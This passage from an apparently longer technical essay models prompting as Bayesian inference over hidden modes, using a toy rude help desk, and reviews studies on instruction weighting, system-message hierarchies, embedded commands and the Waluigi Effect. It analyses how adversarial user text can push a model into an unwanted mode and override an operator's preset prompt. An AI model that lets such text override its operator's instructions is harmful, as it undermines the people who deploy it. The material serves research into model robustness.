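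An average measure of dependence can hide the large effect of a rare prompt. The usual measure is mutual information, which is the KL divergence between the distribution of continuations after a given prompt and the average distribution, averaged over prompts. It is zero only when the continuation is independent of the prompt. In version A, the mutual information between the first and second sentences is only about 0.005 nats, even though one insult raises the probability of another from 1.5% to 17%. The average is low because insults are rare in the text the model writes unprompted, but someone trying to cause trouble will not pick prompts at random from that text.

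Independence can also hold for one part of a prompt. If $T$ is the earlier part and $D$ the later part, $T$ makes no difference once $D$ is fixed when

$$P(c \mid T, D) = P(c \mid D)$$

The restaurant model in the textbook by Jurafsky and Martin always satisfies this condition, because each word depends only on the one before it.

### Models that use part of a prompt

Version B is an extreme case, because a large language model that completely ignored its context would predict text very poorly. A model that partly ignores the prompt is more realistic, and the effect depends on how it does so.

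The figures below come from applying the odds rule to the earlier example, in which α is 0.01 and each rude sentence multiplies the odds by ten. They are not from a published study.

| How the prompt counts | Limit on the probability of the rude mode | Rude sentences needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Every sentence counts fully | 100% | 4 |
| Only the last sentence counts | 9.2% | No number is enough |
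| Only the last two sentences count | 50.3% | No number is enough |
| Each sentence counts with probability one half | 100% | 8 on average |
| Every sentence counts at half strength | 100% | 8 |
| Each sentence counts 60% as much as the one after it | 76% | No number is enough |
| The model ignores the whole prompt one time in five | 80% | No number is enough |

A model that uses only the last sentence cannot accumulate evidence. Its odds after any prompt of rude sentences are 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%, whether the prompt has one sentence or a thousand. A more extreme sentence, "Work it out yourself.", would raise the probability to 34%, but repeating it would not raise the probability further.

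If the model randomly skips sentences, the user only needs a longer prompt. When it skips half of them, four sentences will have counted after eight on average, and the user needs thirteen to be 95% sure that at least four have counted. A model that halves the strength of each sentence is more predictable, because each ratio of ten becomes $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.16, and eight of these multiply to 10,000. In both cases, a longer prompt can still bring the probability of the rude mode as close to 100% as the user wants.

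Fading memory limits how far the odds can rise, for the same reason that thinning evidence did in the previous section. The strengths 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on never add up to more than 2.5, so the odds can rise by a factor of at most $10^{2.5}$, to about 3.2 to 1.

In the last row, the prompt has no effect on 20% of the model's sentences, and for those the rude mode keeps its original 1% probability. Even if the prompt makes rudeness certain in the other 80%, the overall probability is at most 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 80%.

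A short memory keeps a user's rude sentences from accumulating, but it can also stop an operator's polite instructions from having any effect. Those instructions usually come at the beginning of the text, so a model that uses only the last sentence loses them as soon as the user writes anything, and they can't offset even one rude sentence.

Several of these models could look alike in a test that uses a single prompt. A model that stays polite after four rude sentences may have a very small prior weight α, or it may discount the evidence. Testing prompts of increasing length would help tell them apart. In a graph of the log odds against the number of rude sentences, a smaller α lowers the line without changing its slope. Counting every sentence at half strength halves the slope. A fixed memory makes the line flatten once the prompt is longer than the memory.

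### Instructions that count for too little

Trained models sometimes produce the same output with or without an instruction, for different reasons. The instruction may never reach the model. For example, if a conversation exceeds the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can take as input, the software may drop the oldest part. The model may also process the instruction but give it too little weight to change the result. Or developers may have trained the model to disregard that kind of text, such as a command hidden inside a document that it is summarising. The model must still process such text to some extent to recognise that it should disregard it.

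Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Problem of Strong Priors in LMs with Context Extrapolation*, studied cases where a familiar pattern overrides an instruction. They divide a prompt into a task description $T$ and data $D$. The data "induces a strong prior" if the next-token distribution with both parts is close to the distribution with the data alone. Their default measure of closeness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A strong prior in their sense is therefore an approximate version of the condition $P(c \mid T, D) = P(c \mid D)$. (It is unrelated to the prior weight α.)

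One of their examples asks GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, to write the alphabet without the letter H. The prompt gives the letters as far as G. The model's score, or logit, for H is then 3.0 nats higher than for I, which makes the odds about 20 to 1 in favour of H, so the model gets the task wrong. Without the instruction, the gap is 5.7 nats, or about 300 to 1. The instruction moved the odds towards I by a factor of about 15, which was not enough to make I the more probable letter. Someone who looked only at the most probable letter would see H both times and might conclude that the instruction had no effect.

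This suggested a remedy that Douglas and colleagues call context extrapolation. They run the model with and without the instruction, take the difference between the two sets of logits, and add a multiple of that difference to the original logits. In the GPT-2 example they add it four more times, which puts "I" ahead of "H" by 7.8 nats. Slightly more than doubling the instruction's total effect would have been enough to put "I" ahead.

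The method was tested on eleven models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and several OpenAI models. Three of the four tasks came from an earlier collection of problems on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. The table gives the probability of a correct completion for three of the more capable models, before and after adding the instruction's effect twice more.

| Task | Llama 2 13B | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct |
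|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a text that contains a new command, without obeying the command | 32.7% → 41.7% | 52.2% → 82.4% | 80.5% → 85.5% |
| Break off a repeating pattern at the end | 4.1% → 46.5% | 14.1% → 53.8% | 28.5% → 24.4% |
| Answer a question after the meaning of a word has changed | 56.8% → 83.6% | 65.4% → 87.6% | 51.4% → 79.1% |
| Write a familiar sequence with a change | 41.2% → 58.8% | 44.3% → 57.7% | 52.6% → 64.9% |

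The method helped in 41 of the 44 combinations of model and task. The individual results average to a gain of about 15 percentage points, although the paper reports the average as 10 in one place and 30 in another.

These gains are evidence that the instructions were already affecting the models' probabilities, but too weakly. If an instruction had no effect, the logits would be the same with and without it, so adding multiples of their difference would change nothing. For the gains to be so widespread, the instructions must usually have moved the probabilities in the right direction.

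An instruction can also have much less effect when the text around it sets a strong pattern. Douglas and colleagues gave text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, the letters P to S, an instruction to skip the second letter from then on, and then T. The model gave U a probability of 0.98, compared with 0.99 when they left the instruction out. When they kept the instruction but removed the letters P to S, the probability fell to 0.54.

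Douglas and colleagues describe language models as mixtures and take their results as support for this view. But they mean a different kind of mixture from the one in Definition 5. Write $p_C$ for a distribution that takes the whole context into account and $p_L$ for one that follows the local pattern. They assume that the model's next-token distribution is

$$p_M \propto p_C^{\,g}\; p_L^{\,1-g} = p_L \left(\frac{p_C}{p_L}\right)^{g}$$

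for some $g$ between 0 and 1. (They write γ for this exponent.) On the right, the factor in brackets is the evidence from the rest of the context, and $g$ reduces its strength. With $g$ = 1/2, this is the same discount as in the half-strength row of the help-desk table. Adding the instruction's effect twice more would correct the discount exactly if $g$ were 1/3. The formula multiplies probabilities one token at a time, whereas Definition 5 adds the probabilities of whole texts. Success with this method is therefore no evidence that one hidden choice governs a text from start to finish.

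The study is clearly limited as a guide to current systems, because all the models are old and the researchers chose tasks on which they expected failure. However, more capable models did not always do better. On the task with the embedded command, GPT-2 Large succeeded 97.4% of the time, Llama 2 7B 49.5% and Llama 2 13B 32.7%, presumably because a model that is poor at following commands is less likely to follow the embedded one.

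### Context against stored knowledge

A prompt can also contradict what a model learned in training. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) used prompts that assert something false, such as that the capital of France is London, and then ask for the capital. An added instruction tells the model either to use only the context, which makes London the correct answer, or to ignore it, which makes Paris correct. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly under both instructions, so a model that always or never follows the context scores zero.

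After the researchers fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B on 2,048 examples of this task, it scored about 90% on new questions of the same type. With ten examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, it scored about 88%. Performance fell on questions that required a further step of reasoning, and fell a lot in arithmetic. For example, if 5 equals 9 in the context, then (5 + 1)/2 is 5 instead of the usual 3. The models did better when they could copy the answer from the context.

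To find out how the model chose, Minder and colleagues ran it on pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and attention components in each layer bring in information from earlier words. The researchers copied the output of these components at the last token, in layers 12 to 16, from one run into the other, which was enough to switch the answer between London and Paris. But London became probable inside the model only after layer 24. They therefore suggest that the middle layers encode which source to use, and that later layers retrieve the answer.

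They then found a single direction in the model's internal state at layer 16 (a long list of numbers) along which the two instructions differ. They deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the value along this direction by hand, to 6 when the model should use the context and −6 when it should use stored knowledge. The fine-tuned model scored 83% this way, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction.

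The same direction worked in the version of the model without the extra fine-tuning, which scored 73% with no examples of the task. The base model scored 0% without examples, which the researchers attribute to its lack of training in following instructions, but with ten examples in the prompt it did better than the fine-tuned model. The researchers found similar directions in models from the Gemma 2 and Mistral families.

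So a model that answers "Paris" may still have processed the sentence about London. Changing one internal value, without changing the prompt's wording, can make it give the answer from the context. Information from the false sentence can remain available inside the model even when it hardly affects the output, and a test of outputs alone cannot detect this.

The result also shows that one part of a prompt can control how much another part affects the answer. "Ignore the context" makes the answer nearly independent of the claim about London, and "only listen to the context" makes the answer depend on it again. The odds rule allows for this if one calculates the likelihood ratio for the entire prompt. Multiplying fixed ratios for each sentence works in version A but would be a mistake here.

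These experiments concern facts, not politeness or personas. Minder and colleagues leave open whether the same direction affects other behaviour, such as following instructions in general. If it does not, a model could be highly sensitive to facts in its context even though its tone is hard to change.

### Steerability after post-training

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can reduce the effect of examples in a prompt. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compares pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on in-context steerability, which is how well a model shifts its output distribution to match the information in its prompt. The instruction-tuned models did poorly compared with the pretrained ones, which were a very strong baseline.

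The paper also proposes Spectrum Tuning, a different kind of post-training that largely preserves this ability. The test tasks came from data sources outside the training set. On multiple-choice tasks, the Spectrum-tuned models had a lower prediction error than the pretrained models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. On free-text tasks, they matched the pretrained models in 28 of 33 comparisons, did better in four and worse in one. Post-training therefore does not have to make a model less steerable, and the usual methods seem to be responsible for the loss.

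The instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models were also worse calibrated than their pretrained versions in all ten comparisons. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning had the best calibration in 9 of 15 comparisons.

None of this shows how the usual training reduces steerability. It might make the assistant's normal behaviour so probable that a few examples cannot outweigh it, which would change the prior weight. Or it might weaken the effect of each example. Only the second discounts the evidence in the prompt, but both would make the model harder to steer with a prompt of fixed length.

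The Llama 2 experiments by Wolf and colleagues fit the first explanation better, since each sentence appeared to provide stronger evidence in the chat model than in the base model. But those experiments examined unwanted behaviour in one small model, while *Spectrum Tuning* covers a range of ordinary tasks, so the two findings may have different causes.

### Conflicting instructions

Developers sometimes want a model to disregard part of its input. For example, a company might require formal English in its system message, which comes before the conversation, and a user might then ask for slang. Many deployed systems are supposed to give the system message priority. A model that did this reliably would behave like version B only in its level of formality, which would stay the same whatever the user asked for, while the rest of its reply would still depend on the user's message.

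This kind of independence depends on the system message, because if the company removed its rule, the user's request for slang should count again. The model therefore has to process both instructions, detect the conflict and take account of who gave each one. A model with a short memory would fail at this, because it could lose the company's rule and keep the user's request.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six leading models of the time followed such a hierarchy. The models were inconsistent even when the conflict was over simple formatting. Separating system and user messages did not reliably give the system message priority. The models were also strongly biased towards certain kinds of constraint, whichever instruction was supposed to take precedence.

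This kind of preference can easily look like obedience. Suppose a model tends to write formally whenever two instructions disagree about tone. If the company asks for formality and the user asks for slang, the model will appear to respect the hierarchy. Swapping the two requests would reveal the problem, because the model would then follow the user. The model processes the content of both messages but neglects the label that shows whose instruction has priority.

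The theorem on preset prompts treats the system message as ordinary earlier text, which the user can outweigh. That assumption would fail if models reliably prioritised system messages over user messages, since no amount of user text could then change behaviour the company had fixed. The models that Geng and colleagues tested did not separate the two reliably enough to provide this protection, and careful prompting and fine-tuning brought only modest improvements.

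## What happens when the mode can change partway through?

In version C of the help-desk model, a text can start politely, turn rude for a few sentences and then turn polite again. A rude prompt suggests that the clerk was rude, but the mode may have changed by the next sentence, so the prompt is weaker evidence about the continuation than it is in version A.

### Weighing a sentence, then allowing for a switch

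Let $y$ be the probability we assign, before reading a sentence, that it comes from the rude mode. Computing the corresponding probability for the next sentence from $y$ takes two steps.

The first is the odds rule from version A. Multiplying the odds, $y/(1-y)$, by the sentence's likelihood ratio gives new odds, which convert to a new probability $x$ that the rude mode produced this sentence.

The second step allows for a switch. If the current sentence is rude, the next one comes from the rude mode with probability $1-q$, and if the current one is polite, with probability $p$. The new value of $y$ is therefore

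$$y_{\text{next}} = x(1-q) + (1-x)\,p = p + (1-p-q)\,x$$

In version C, p = 0.002 and q = 0.198, so the second step multiplies $x$ by 0.8 and adds 0.002. Suppose, as before, that each sentence of the prompt is ten times as probable under the rude mode.

| Sentence of the prompt | Rude-mode probability before reading it | After weighing it | For the next sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.2% | 7.5% |
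| 2 | 7.5% | 44.9% | 36.1% |
| 3 | 36.1% | 85.0% | 68.2% |
| 4 | 68.2% | 95.5% | 76.6% |

After four sentences, there is a 95.5% chance that the fourth came from the rude mode. But the model's own first sentence has only a 76.6% chance of coming from that mode, compared with 99.0% in version A.

### Limits that apply to every prompt

A prompt can affect the next sentence's mode only by changing $x$, which lies between 0 and 1. So as long as $p + q$ is less than 1, the probability that the next sentence is in the rude mode lies between $p$ and $1-q$. For version C, that range is 0.2% to 80.2%. The same formula gives 0 to 100% for version A and 1% at both ends for version B.

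Extra length soon stops raising the probability. It levels off at 78.0% with a ratio of ten per sentence, and at 79.8% with a ratio of 50, which is the ratio for "Work it out yourself."

The floor matters as much as the ceiling, because it limits what an operator's preset prompt can do. If ten copies of "Happy to help with that." come before the four rude sentences, the rude mode's probability ends up at about two in a million in version A. In version C it reaches 73%, only slightly below the 77% without the preset. A thousand copies would protect no better than ten, because they can't push the probability below 0.2%, and a few rude sentences are enough to bring it back up from there.

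This also helps the operator. Three pleasantries in a row bring the probability of the rude mode back to about 1%, however many rude sentences a user has already written.

The order of the sentences also matters in version C, though it never does in version A. For a prompt made of two insults and two pleasantries, version A gives the rude mode a probability of 42% in any order. In version C, the probability is 67% if the insults come last and 5% if they come first.

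### How quickly the effect fades

If the user stops after the four rude sentences and the model writes the rest, the model's first sentence has a 76.6% chance of coming from the rude mode. The chance falls to 61.5% for its second sentence, 49.4% for its third and 25.8% for its sixth.

These are averages over all the continuations the model could write. Each new sentence is also evidence about the mode, so in any single text the probability jumps up or down. Those jumps cancel on average, so only the switching step changes the average. In version C, that step moves it a fifth of the way back to its long-run value, $p/(p+q)$, which is 1%. In general, the average difference a prompt makes is multiplied by $1-p-q$ with each later sentence. In version C this factor is 0.8, so half of the difference is gone after about three sentences.

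| Probability of the rude mode | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| After one rude sentence | 9.2% | 1% | 7.5% |
| After two | 50.3% | 1% | 36.1% |
| After four | 99.0% | 1% | 76.6% |
| Five sentences further on | 99.0% | 1% | 25.8% |
| Twenty sentences further on | 99.0% | 1% | 1.9% |
| Upper limit for any prompt | 100% | 1% | 80.2% |
| Lower limit for any prompt | 0% | 1% | 0.2% |

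So a user of version A only needs to write one good prompt, but a user of version C has to keep adding rude text.

### The same rule in research on perception

Psychologists use this update to study how people judge a signal that may change without warning. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived it for two possible sources that swap with the same probability $H$ at each step, which they call the hazard rate. This is the case p = q = H. If $L$ is the log odds after weighing the latest observation, the log odds before the next one are

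$$\psi(L) = L + \ln\left(\frac{1-H}{H} + e^{-L}\right) - \ln\left(\frac{1-H}{H} + e^{L}\right)$$

When $L$ is near zero, this is roughly $(1-2H)L$, so a fixed fraction of the evidence is lost at each step. When $L$ is large, it levels off at $\ln\frac{1-H}{H}$. With $H = 0.1$, that limit is 2.2 nats, or a probability of 90%. If $H$ is zero, evidence accumulates without loss, as in version A, and if $H$ is one half, the history is irrelevant, as in version B.

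This makes version C different from the models with fading memory in the previous section, which discounted every old sentence by a fixed fraction. In version C, weak evidence fades gradually, but when evidence is strong, the part above the ceiling is lost at once.

Glaze and colleagues tested the rule on people. In one task, 48 subjects saw a star on a screen and judged which of two triangles had produced it. The hazard rate varied from 0.05 to 0.95 between blocks of trials. The full rule fitted the choices of 34 of the 48 subjects better than a simple leak with no ceiling. But the subjects adjusted too little when the hazard rate changed. For each rise of 0.1 in the true rate, the rate implied by their choices typically rose by only about 0.04.

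A second task, with 13 subjects, shows the drawback of expecting few changes. The subjects watched moving dots that sometimes reversed direction, and reported the final direction. When the motion was weak and the display ended within 0.3 seconds of a reversal, they were right only 7% of the time if reversals came once every ten seconds on average, but 40% of the time if there were two a second. When the display ran for longer after the last reversal, they were right more often with rare reversals (84%) than with frequent ones (70%).

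These results are about people and are not evidence that a language model calculates this way. The trade-off comes from the mathematics, though, so it would apply to any system that predicts text with changing modes. Low switching rates make a long, consistent prompt count for more, but also make predictions slower to follow a real change.

### Why the mixture theorem does not cover version C

Wolf and colleagues' theorem requires an ill-behaved component that has a fixed positive weight and stays bad after every prefix (Definition 5). Version C has a rude mode but no such component. The argument for this claim about Version C is not from a published paper.

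If a component of weight $a$ does something with probability $\delta$, the whole model does it with probability at least $a\delta$, by the inequality used for version B. So the component can't do anything the model never does.

In version C, every text switches repeatedly between the two modes and spends 1% of its sentences in the rude one. By the law of large numbers for such processes, the average politeness score over a single text approaches +0.57 with probability 1 as the text gets longer. The model therefore has zero probability of producing a text whose average converges to any other value, and so does the component. But Definition 5 requires the component's expected score to be at most $\gamma$, a negative number, at every sentence, so no component can satisfy it.

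The same reasoning applies to any number of modes, as long as every mode can eventually lead to every other and the long-run average score is not negative.

Real texts end, so a version for finite lengths is more useful. If the component's expected score is at most $\gamma$ at every sentence, so is its expected average over $n$ sentences. Scores never go below −1, so the average must be negative with probability at least $|\gamma|$. Hence

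$$a \le \frac{P(\text{the average score of the first } n \text{ sentences is negative})}{|\gamma|}$$

where $P$ is the probability under the whole model. Take γ = −0.40, the rude mode's own average. For a single sentence the limit on $a$ is 3.7%, which leaves plenty of room for the 1% component in version A. At 100 sentences, a standard bound on sums of this kind (the Chernoff bound) puts the limit for version C below 1 in 10,000, and at 500 sentences it is below $10^{-21}$.

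Over short texts, then, version C can look like a mixture. What counts as short depends on how long a mode lasts. The rude mode lasts $1/q$ sentences on average, which is about five in version C. If q were 0.001, with p reduced to keep the rude share at 1%, rude stretches would last 1,000 sentences on average. Four rude sentences would then raise the probability of the rude mode to 98.9%, almost the same as in version A. A test with prompts of a few sentences could not distinguish such a model from a mixture. The Llama 2 chat model that Wolf and colleagues tested switched to unwanted behaviour after about three sentences of unwanted text, which is compatible with either structure.

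The theorem's conclusion also doesn't hold for version C. For the mixture, some prompt brings the expected score of the next sentence below −0.39. In version C, the three available sentences can bring it down only to about −0.20. A help desk that averages −0.20 still insults many of its customers, so this limit doesn't make version C safe. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that fails Definition 5, but a prompt may still cause that model to do a lot of harm.

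### When the rude mode is permanent

Even when the mode can change, a prompt can make rudeness nearly certain in one case, when a clerk who turns rude never recovers. Then q is zero, so the ceiling, $1-q$, is 100%. With p still at 0.002, four rude sentences raise the probability of the rude mode to 99%, and the effect does not fade.

(The rude share no longer stays at 1%, because polite texts keep turning rude without any prompt. After about 340 sentences, half of them have.)

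This model still fails Definition 5 if we split it in the obvious way, into texts that are rude from the start and texts that begin politely. The always-rude component has a weight of 1% and behaves badly after every prefix, as the definition requires, but the two components don't meet the distinguishability requirement. After a page of insults, a text that began politely has almost certainly turned rude too, so both components predict the same next sentence and further insults provide almost no evidence about which one produced the text.

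The total evidence has a limit. The other component can generate any text that the always-rude component can, by producing the first sentence in polite mode and then switching immediately. The switch has probability 0.002, and the first sentence is one tenth as probable in polite mode as in rude mode, so the likelihood ratio between the components cannot exceed 10/0.002, or 5,000, which is 8.5 nats. Wolf and colleagues also have a weaker condition, which allows the evidence per sentence to shrink but requires the total to grow without limit, so it is not met either.

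The prompt still works because once both components produce rude text, it doesn't matter which one the text comes from. Definition 5 is sufficient for this kind of control but not necessary.

### A lasting choice with changing states inside it

Real documents probably combine the two structures. Xie and colleagues analysed this combination, in which a lasting concept sets the rules for how the hidden states change.

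Suppose the shop in the help-desk example has two branches. The good branch follows version C. The bad branch has the same q, but its p is also 0.198, so half of all its sentences are rude. Each text comes from one branch, which never changes, so evidence about the branch keeps accumulating even though evidence about the clerk's current mood soon becomes outdated. A long prompt with many rude passages would show that the text comes from the bad branch, and a hundred sentences later the rude mode would still have a probability of about 50%. But the probability that the next sentence is rude still could not exceed 80.2%, because a rude clerk recovers at the same rate at either branch.

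Xie and colleagues studied a harder problem than a prompt that simply continues a document. Their prompts string together unrelated examples, like the sentences about Einstein and Gandhi, with a delimiter such as a new line in between. Biographies rarely jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, so the joins are improbable text under every concept, and they can mislead. The paper gives a condition under which the examples outweigh the joins. For an example of $k$ tokens, every wrong concept must satisfy

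$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_j > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Here $D_j$ is the average evidence, as a KL divergence, that the $j$-th token gives for the right concept over the wrong one. The two error terms are

$$\epsilon_{\text{start}} = \ln\frac{1}{c_8}, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{delim}} = 2\ln\frac{c_2}{c_1} + \ln\frac{c_4}{c_3}$$

The constant $c_8$ is a lower limit on the probability that a document under the right concept starts in any given state. It is needed because each example starts afresh, in a state where documents may rarely start. The other constants concern the delimiter. The chance of moving to a delimiter is always above $c_1$ under the right concept and always below $c_2$ under the wrong ones. The chance that a document starts with a delimiter is between $c_3$ and $c_4$.

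As an illustration with made-up numbers, if there are 100 equally likely starting states, $\epsilon_{\text{start}}$ is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If $c_2$ is twice $c_1$, and $c_3$ equals $c_4$, then $\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$ is 1.4 nats. Each example must then provide more than their sum, 6.0 nats. If every token provides one nat, an eight-token example is long enough but a three-token example is not.

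When the condition holds, each further example lowers the odds of every wrong concept by some factor on average. As the number of examples goes to infinity, only the right concept is left, and the model's most probable answer is the best one available. This also assumes that the examples begin roughly the way text after a delimiter does in training. Each example adds a fixed amount of error, but the evidence it provides grows with its length, so longer examples help even if the extra words have nothing to do with the answer.

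Xie and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 with LAMBADA, a test in which the model completes a passage. Five short examples gave an accuracy of 69.8%, and five examples about twice as long gave 70.7%. Repeating each short example, which also doubles the prompt's length, gave 69.6%. Ten different short examples did best, at 71.4%. The pattern fits the theory, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence for it.

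If the condition fails for some wrong concept, that concept is hard to tell from the right one. Concepts that are hard to tell apart tend to predict similar answers, so confusing them usually does little harm. Under further assumptions, the paper proves that the extra error in this case shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$.

### The GINC experiments

The theory assumes a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly. To see whether real networks come close, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a small artificial data set with five concepts and 1,000 training documents of 10,240 tokens each. Every hidden state combines one of ten entities (such as Einstein) with one of ten properties (such as nationality), and the pair determines the token. The entity stays the same from one token to the next with probability at least 0.9. The property changes much faster, by rules that depend on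 the concept.

The researchers trained several small networks on these documents, then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Most of the networks were transformers, the design behind today's large language models, and one was an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length, as the theory predicts. The table shows the accuracy with 64 examples of ten tokens each.

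| Network | 50 different tokens | 100 different tokens | 150 different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

A larger vocabulary made the task easier, even though it meant more possible answers. Xie and colleagues explain that the network has to infer the current hidden state as well as the concept, and that a larger vocabulary makes the state easier to infer because fewer states share the same token. They suggest that the LSTM may have done so well because it processes text in much the same way as a hidden Markov model produces it.

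They also stress that the 16-layer transformer beat the 12-layer one on the smallest vocabulary, although both predicted ordinary documents equally well. The evidence for this difference is weak. The gap was 3.5 points, with margins of error of 3.4 and 7.1 points, and the 12-layer transformer did better with a vocabulary of 150 tokens.

The ablations, which removed one feature of the data at a time, are more informative. When the researchers trained the four-layer transformer on documents from a single concept, extra examples in the prompt no longer helped, because there was no choice of concept to infer from them. Training on random transitions failed too, even though such data contain every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. But without the extra persistence of the entities, learning from the prompt still generally worked, though less well with 50 tokens. Learning from the prompt depended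 on a choice of concept that lasts for the whole document and differs between documents.

Prompts from five concepts absent from training also failed. This fits the view that a prompt mostly selects among the modes a model already has.

Two further results concern the joins between examples. In one variant of GINC, with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unnatural format lowers accuracy until the evidence from the examples outweighs its effect. When they tried all 24 orders of each set of four examples, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points.

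The effect of example order is a known puzzle for theories of in-context learning. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, list it among the things that neither their own account nor that of Xie and colleagues explains. The theorem in the GINC paper indeed doesn't cover order, since it describes the limit of infinitely many examples. But a hidden Markov model is sensitive to order, as the prompt with two insults and two pleasantries showed, so we should expect some variation from short prompts even with perfect inference. It is unclear how much of the 10 to 40 points comes from this. The experiment used the four-layer transformer with 50 tokens, the least accurate combination in the table, so much of the variation could be the network's own error.

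### Memory as a state that never changes

A single hidden Markov model can represent both the lasting concept and the changing state. Han and colleagues build one by combining the models for all tasks into one large model. In the help-desk example, the states would be "good branch, polite", "good branch, rude", "bad branch, polite" and "bad branch, rude", with no transitions between the good and bad branches.

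The long-run-average argument applies only when every state eventually leads to every other, so that all long texts have the same average. With two separate branches, texts from the good branch and the bad branch settle at different averages, and each branch is a genuine component with a fixed weight. Whether Definition 5 holds then depends on how the bad branch behaves. In the bad branch described above, the average score is +0.09, which is not bad enough to satisfy the definition.

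*Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?* (Wei, Xie and Ma, 2022) uses a "memory-augmented" hidden Markov model, which divides the lasting part into several memory cells. The cells are filled once per text and then stay fixed. The changing state selects a cell and a grammatical role for each word. In the paper's example, "The cow in the pasture rolled on the grass happily", one cell holds the subject, another the location and a third the sentiment. The word "pasture" appears when the state selects the location cell and the role of noun.

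They asked how easily such hidden information can be read from a trained model's predictions. Their model fills in missing words using the text on both sides, so the question is about recognising a mode rather than continuing in it. For an ordinary hidden Markov model, they prove that a simple classifier can recover facts about the hidden state if every state has a sufficiently distinctive distribution over words. That condition cannot hold when there are more states than words. For facts held in memory, only some positions in the text need to be informative, which is a weaker requirement. The classifier can concentrate on those positions and skip words such as "the", which reveal almost nothing about the topic.

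Wei and colleagues also analysed soft prompts, which are lists of numbers tuned by an optimiser and placed before the input, as a written prompt would be. A suitable soft prompt can rule out hidden states that are irrelevant to the task, so the remaining ones are easier to tell apart. This relaxes the requirements further for both kinds of model.

In simulations with a vocabulary of ten symbols, adding a soft prompt raised accuracy for every number of hidden states from 4 to 30, with the largest gains when there were more states than symbols. Without a soft prompt, the classifier came close to 100% accuracy when the training data had a memory component, but not when the data came from ordinary hidden Markov models. This is not quite an equal comparison, because the classifier for the memory data could use every position in the text and the other could use only the first. But that difference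 partly reflects how much evidence a text offers in each case, since any sentence can carry evidence about something that stays fixed, while evidence about a passing state comes mainly from the few sentences around it.

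## Does a model's own output move it from one mode to another?

In the earlier examples, a user wrote the insults, but a language model's own sentences also become part of the text it continues. If the help-desk model in version A writes "Work it out yourself." once, the probability of the rude mode rises from 1% to 34%, as it would if a customer had typed it. A long conversation might therefore seem able to move into the rude mode even if no user writes an insult.

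But a user can pick a sentence because it favours the rude mode, however improbable that sentence is. The model samples its sentences, so it writes an insult only with the probability it assigns to one.

### The Waluigi argument

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Cleo Nardo (2023) argued that conversations tend to end in the bad mode. The name comes from Nintendo's video games, where Waluigi is Luigi's ill-natured counterpart. In the post, a "luigi" is the well-behaved character that a developer wants, and a "waluigi" is a character with the opposite trait who may be pretending to be a luigi.

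Nardo gives the example of a prompt in which a character called Bob agrees that he hates croissants. Someone who read this dialogue on the first page of a novel might suspect that Bob secretly loves croissants and will rebel by the last chapter. A model trained on novels would presumably give that possibility some weight too. Similarly, a forum rule against discussing a topic suggests that people there do discuss it. These arguments are about how much weight the bad mode has at the start of a conversation.

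Nardo also argued that a waluigi can behave like a luigi indefinitely, but not the reverse. If Bob criticises croissants, he could still be either character, but if he praises them even once, the luigi is ruled out for good. Nardo therefore conjectured that waluigis are "attractor states", which a conversation eventually reaches and doesn't leave.

As evidence, Nardo pointed to conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and never turned friendly again. But people had collected these conversations because the chatbot behaved badly in them, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. The users' messages may also have kept it rude.

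### Two simple programs

One commenter objected that a chance of collapse at every step doesn't make collapse certain, because the chance may keep shrinking. Another gave the example of two programs, "Luigi", which always outputs A, and "Waluigi", which outputs A or B with equal probability. The odds between them start even, and each A halves the odds that the program is Waluigi.

| Outputs so far, all A | Probability of Waluigi | Chance that the next output is B |
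|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.05% |

The chance that a B ever appears is 50%, the probability that Waluigi was running from the start. The other half of the texts contain only As.

Nardo argued that no behaviour is likely for a luigi but very unlikely for a waluigi. That is true here of a single output but not of a long run, because the weak evidence from each good output adds up. Ten As in a row are certain under Luigi but have a probability of 1 in 1,024 under Waluigi.

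### Why the average stays put

The same holds for any mixture model. Let $w$ be the probability of the rude mode after some text $x$. After the model writes a sentence $s$, which has probability $P(s \mid x)$ under the whole mixture, the odds rule gives the rude mode a new weight

$$w' = \frac{w\,P_{\text{rude}}(s \mid x)}{P(s \mid x)}$$

To average $w'$ over the sentences the model might write, we multiply each value by the probability of its sentence and add the results. The factor $P(s \mid x)$ cancels:

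$$E[w'] = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\,\frac{w\,P_{\text{rude}}(s \mid x)}{P(s \mid x)} = w \sum_s P_{\text{rude}}(s \mid x) = w$$

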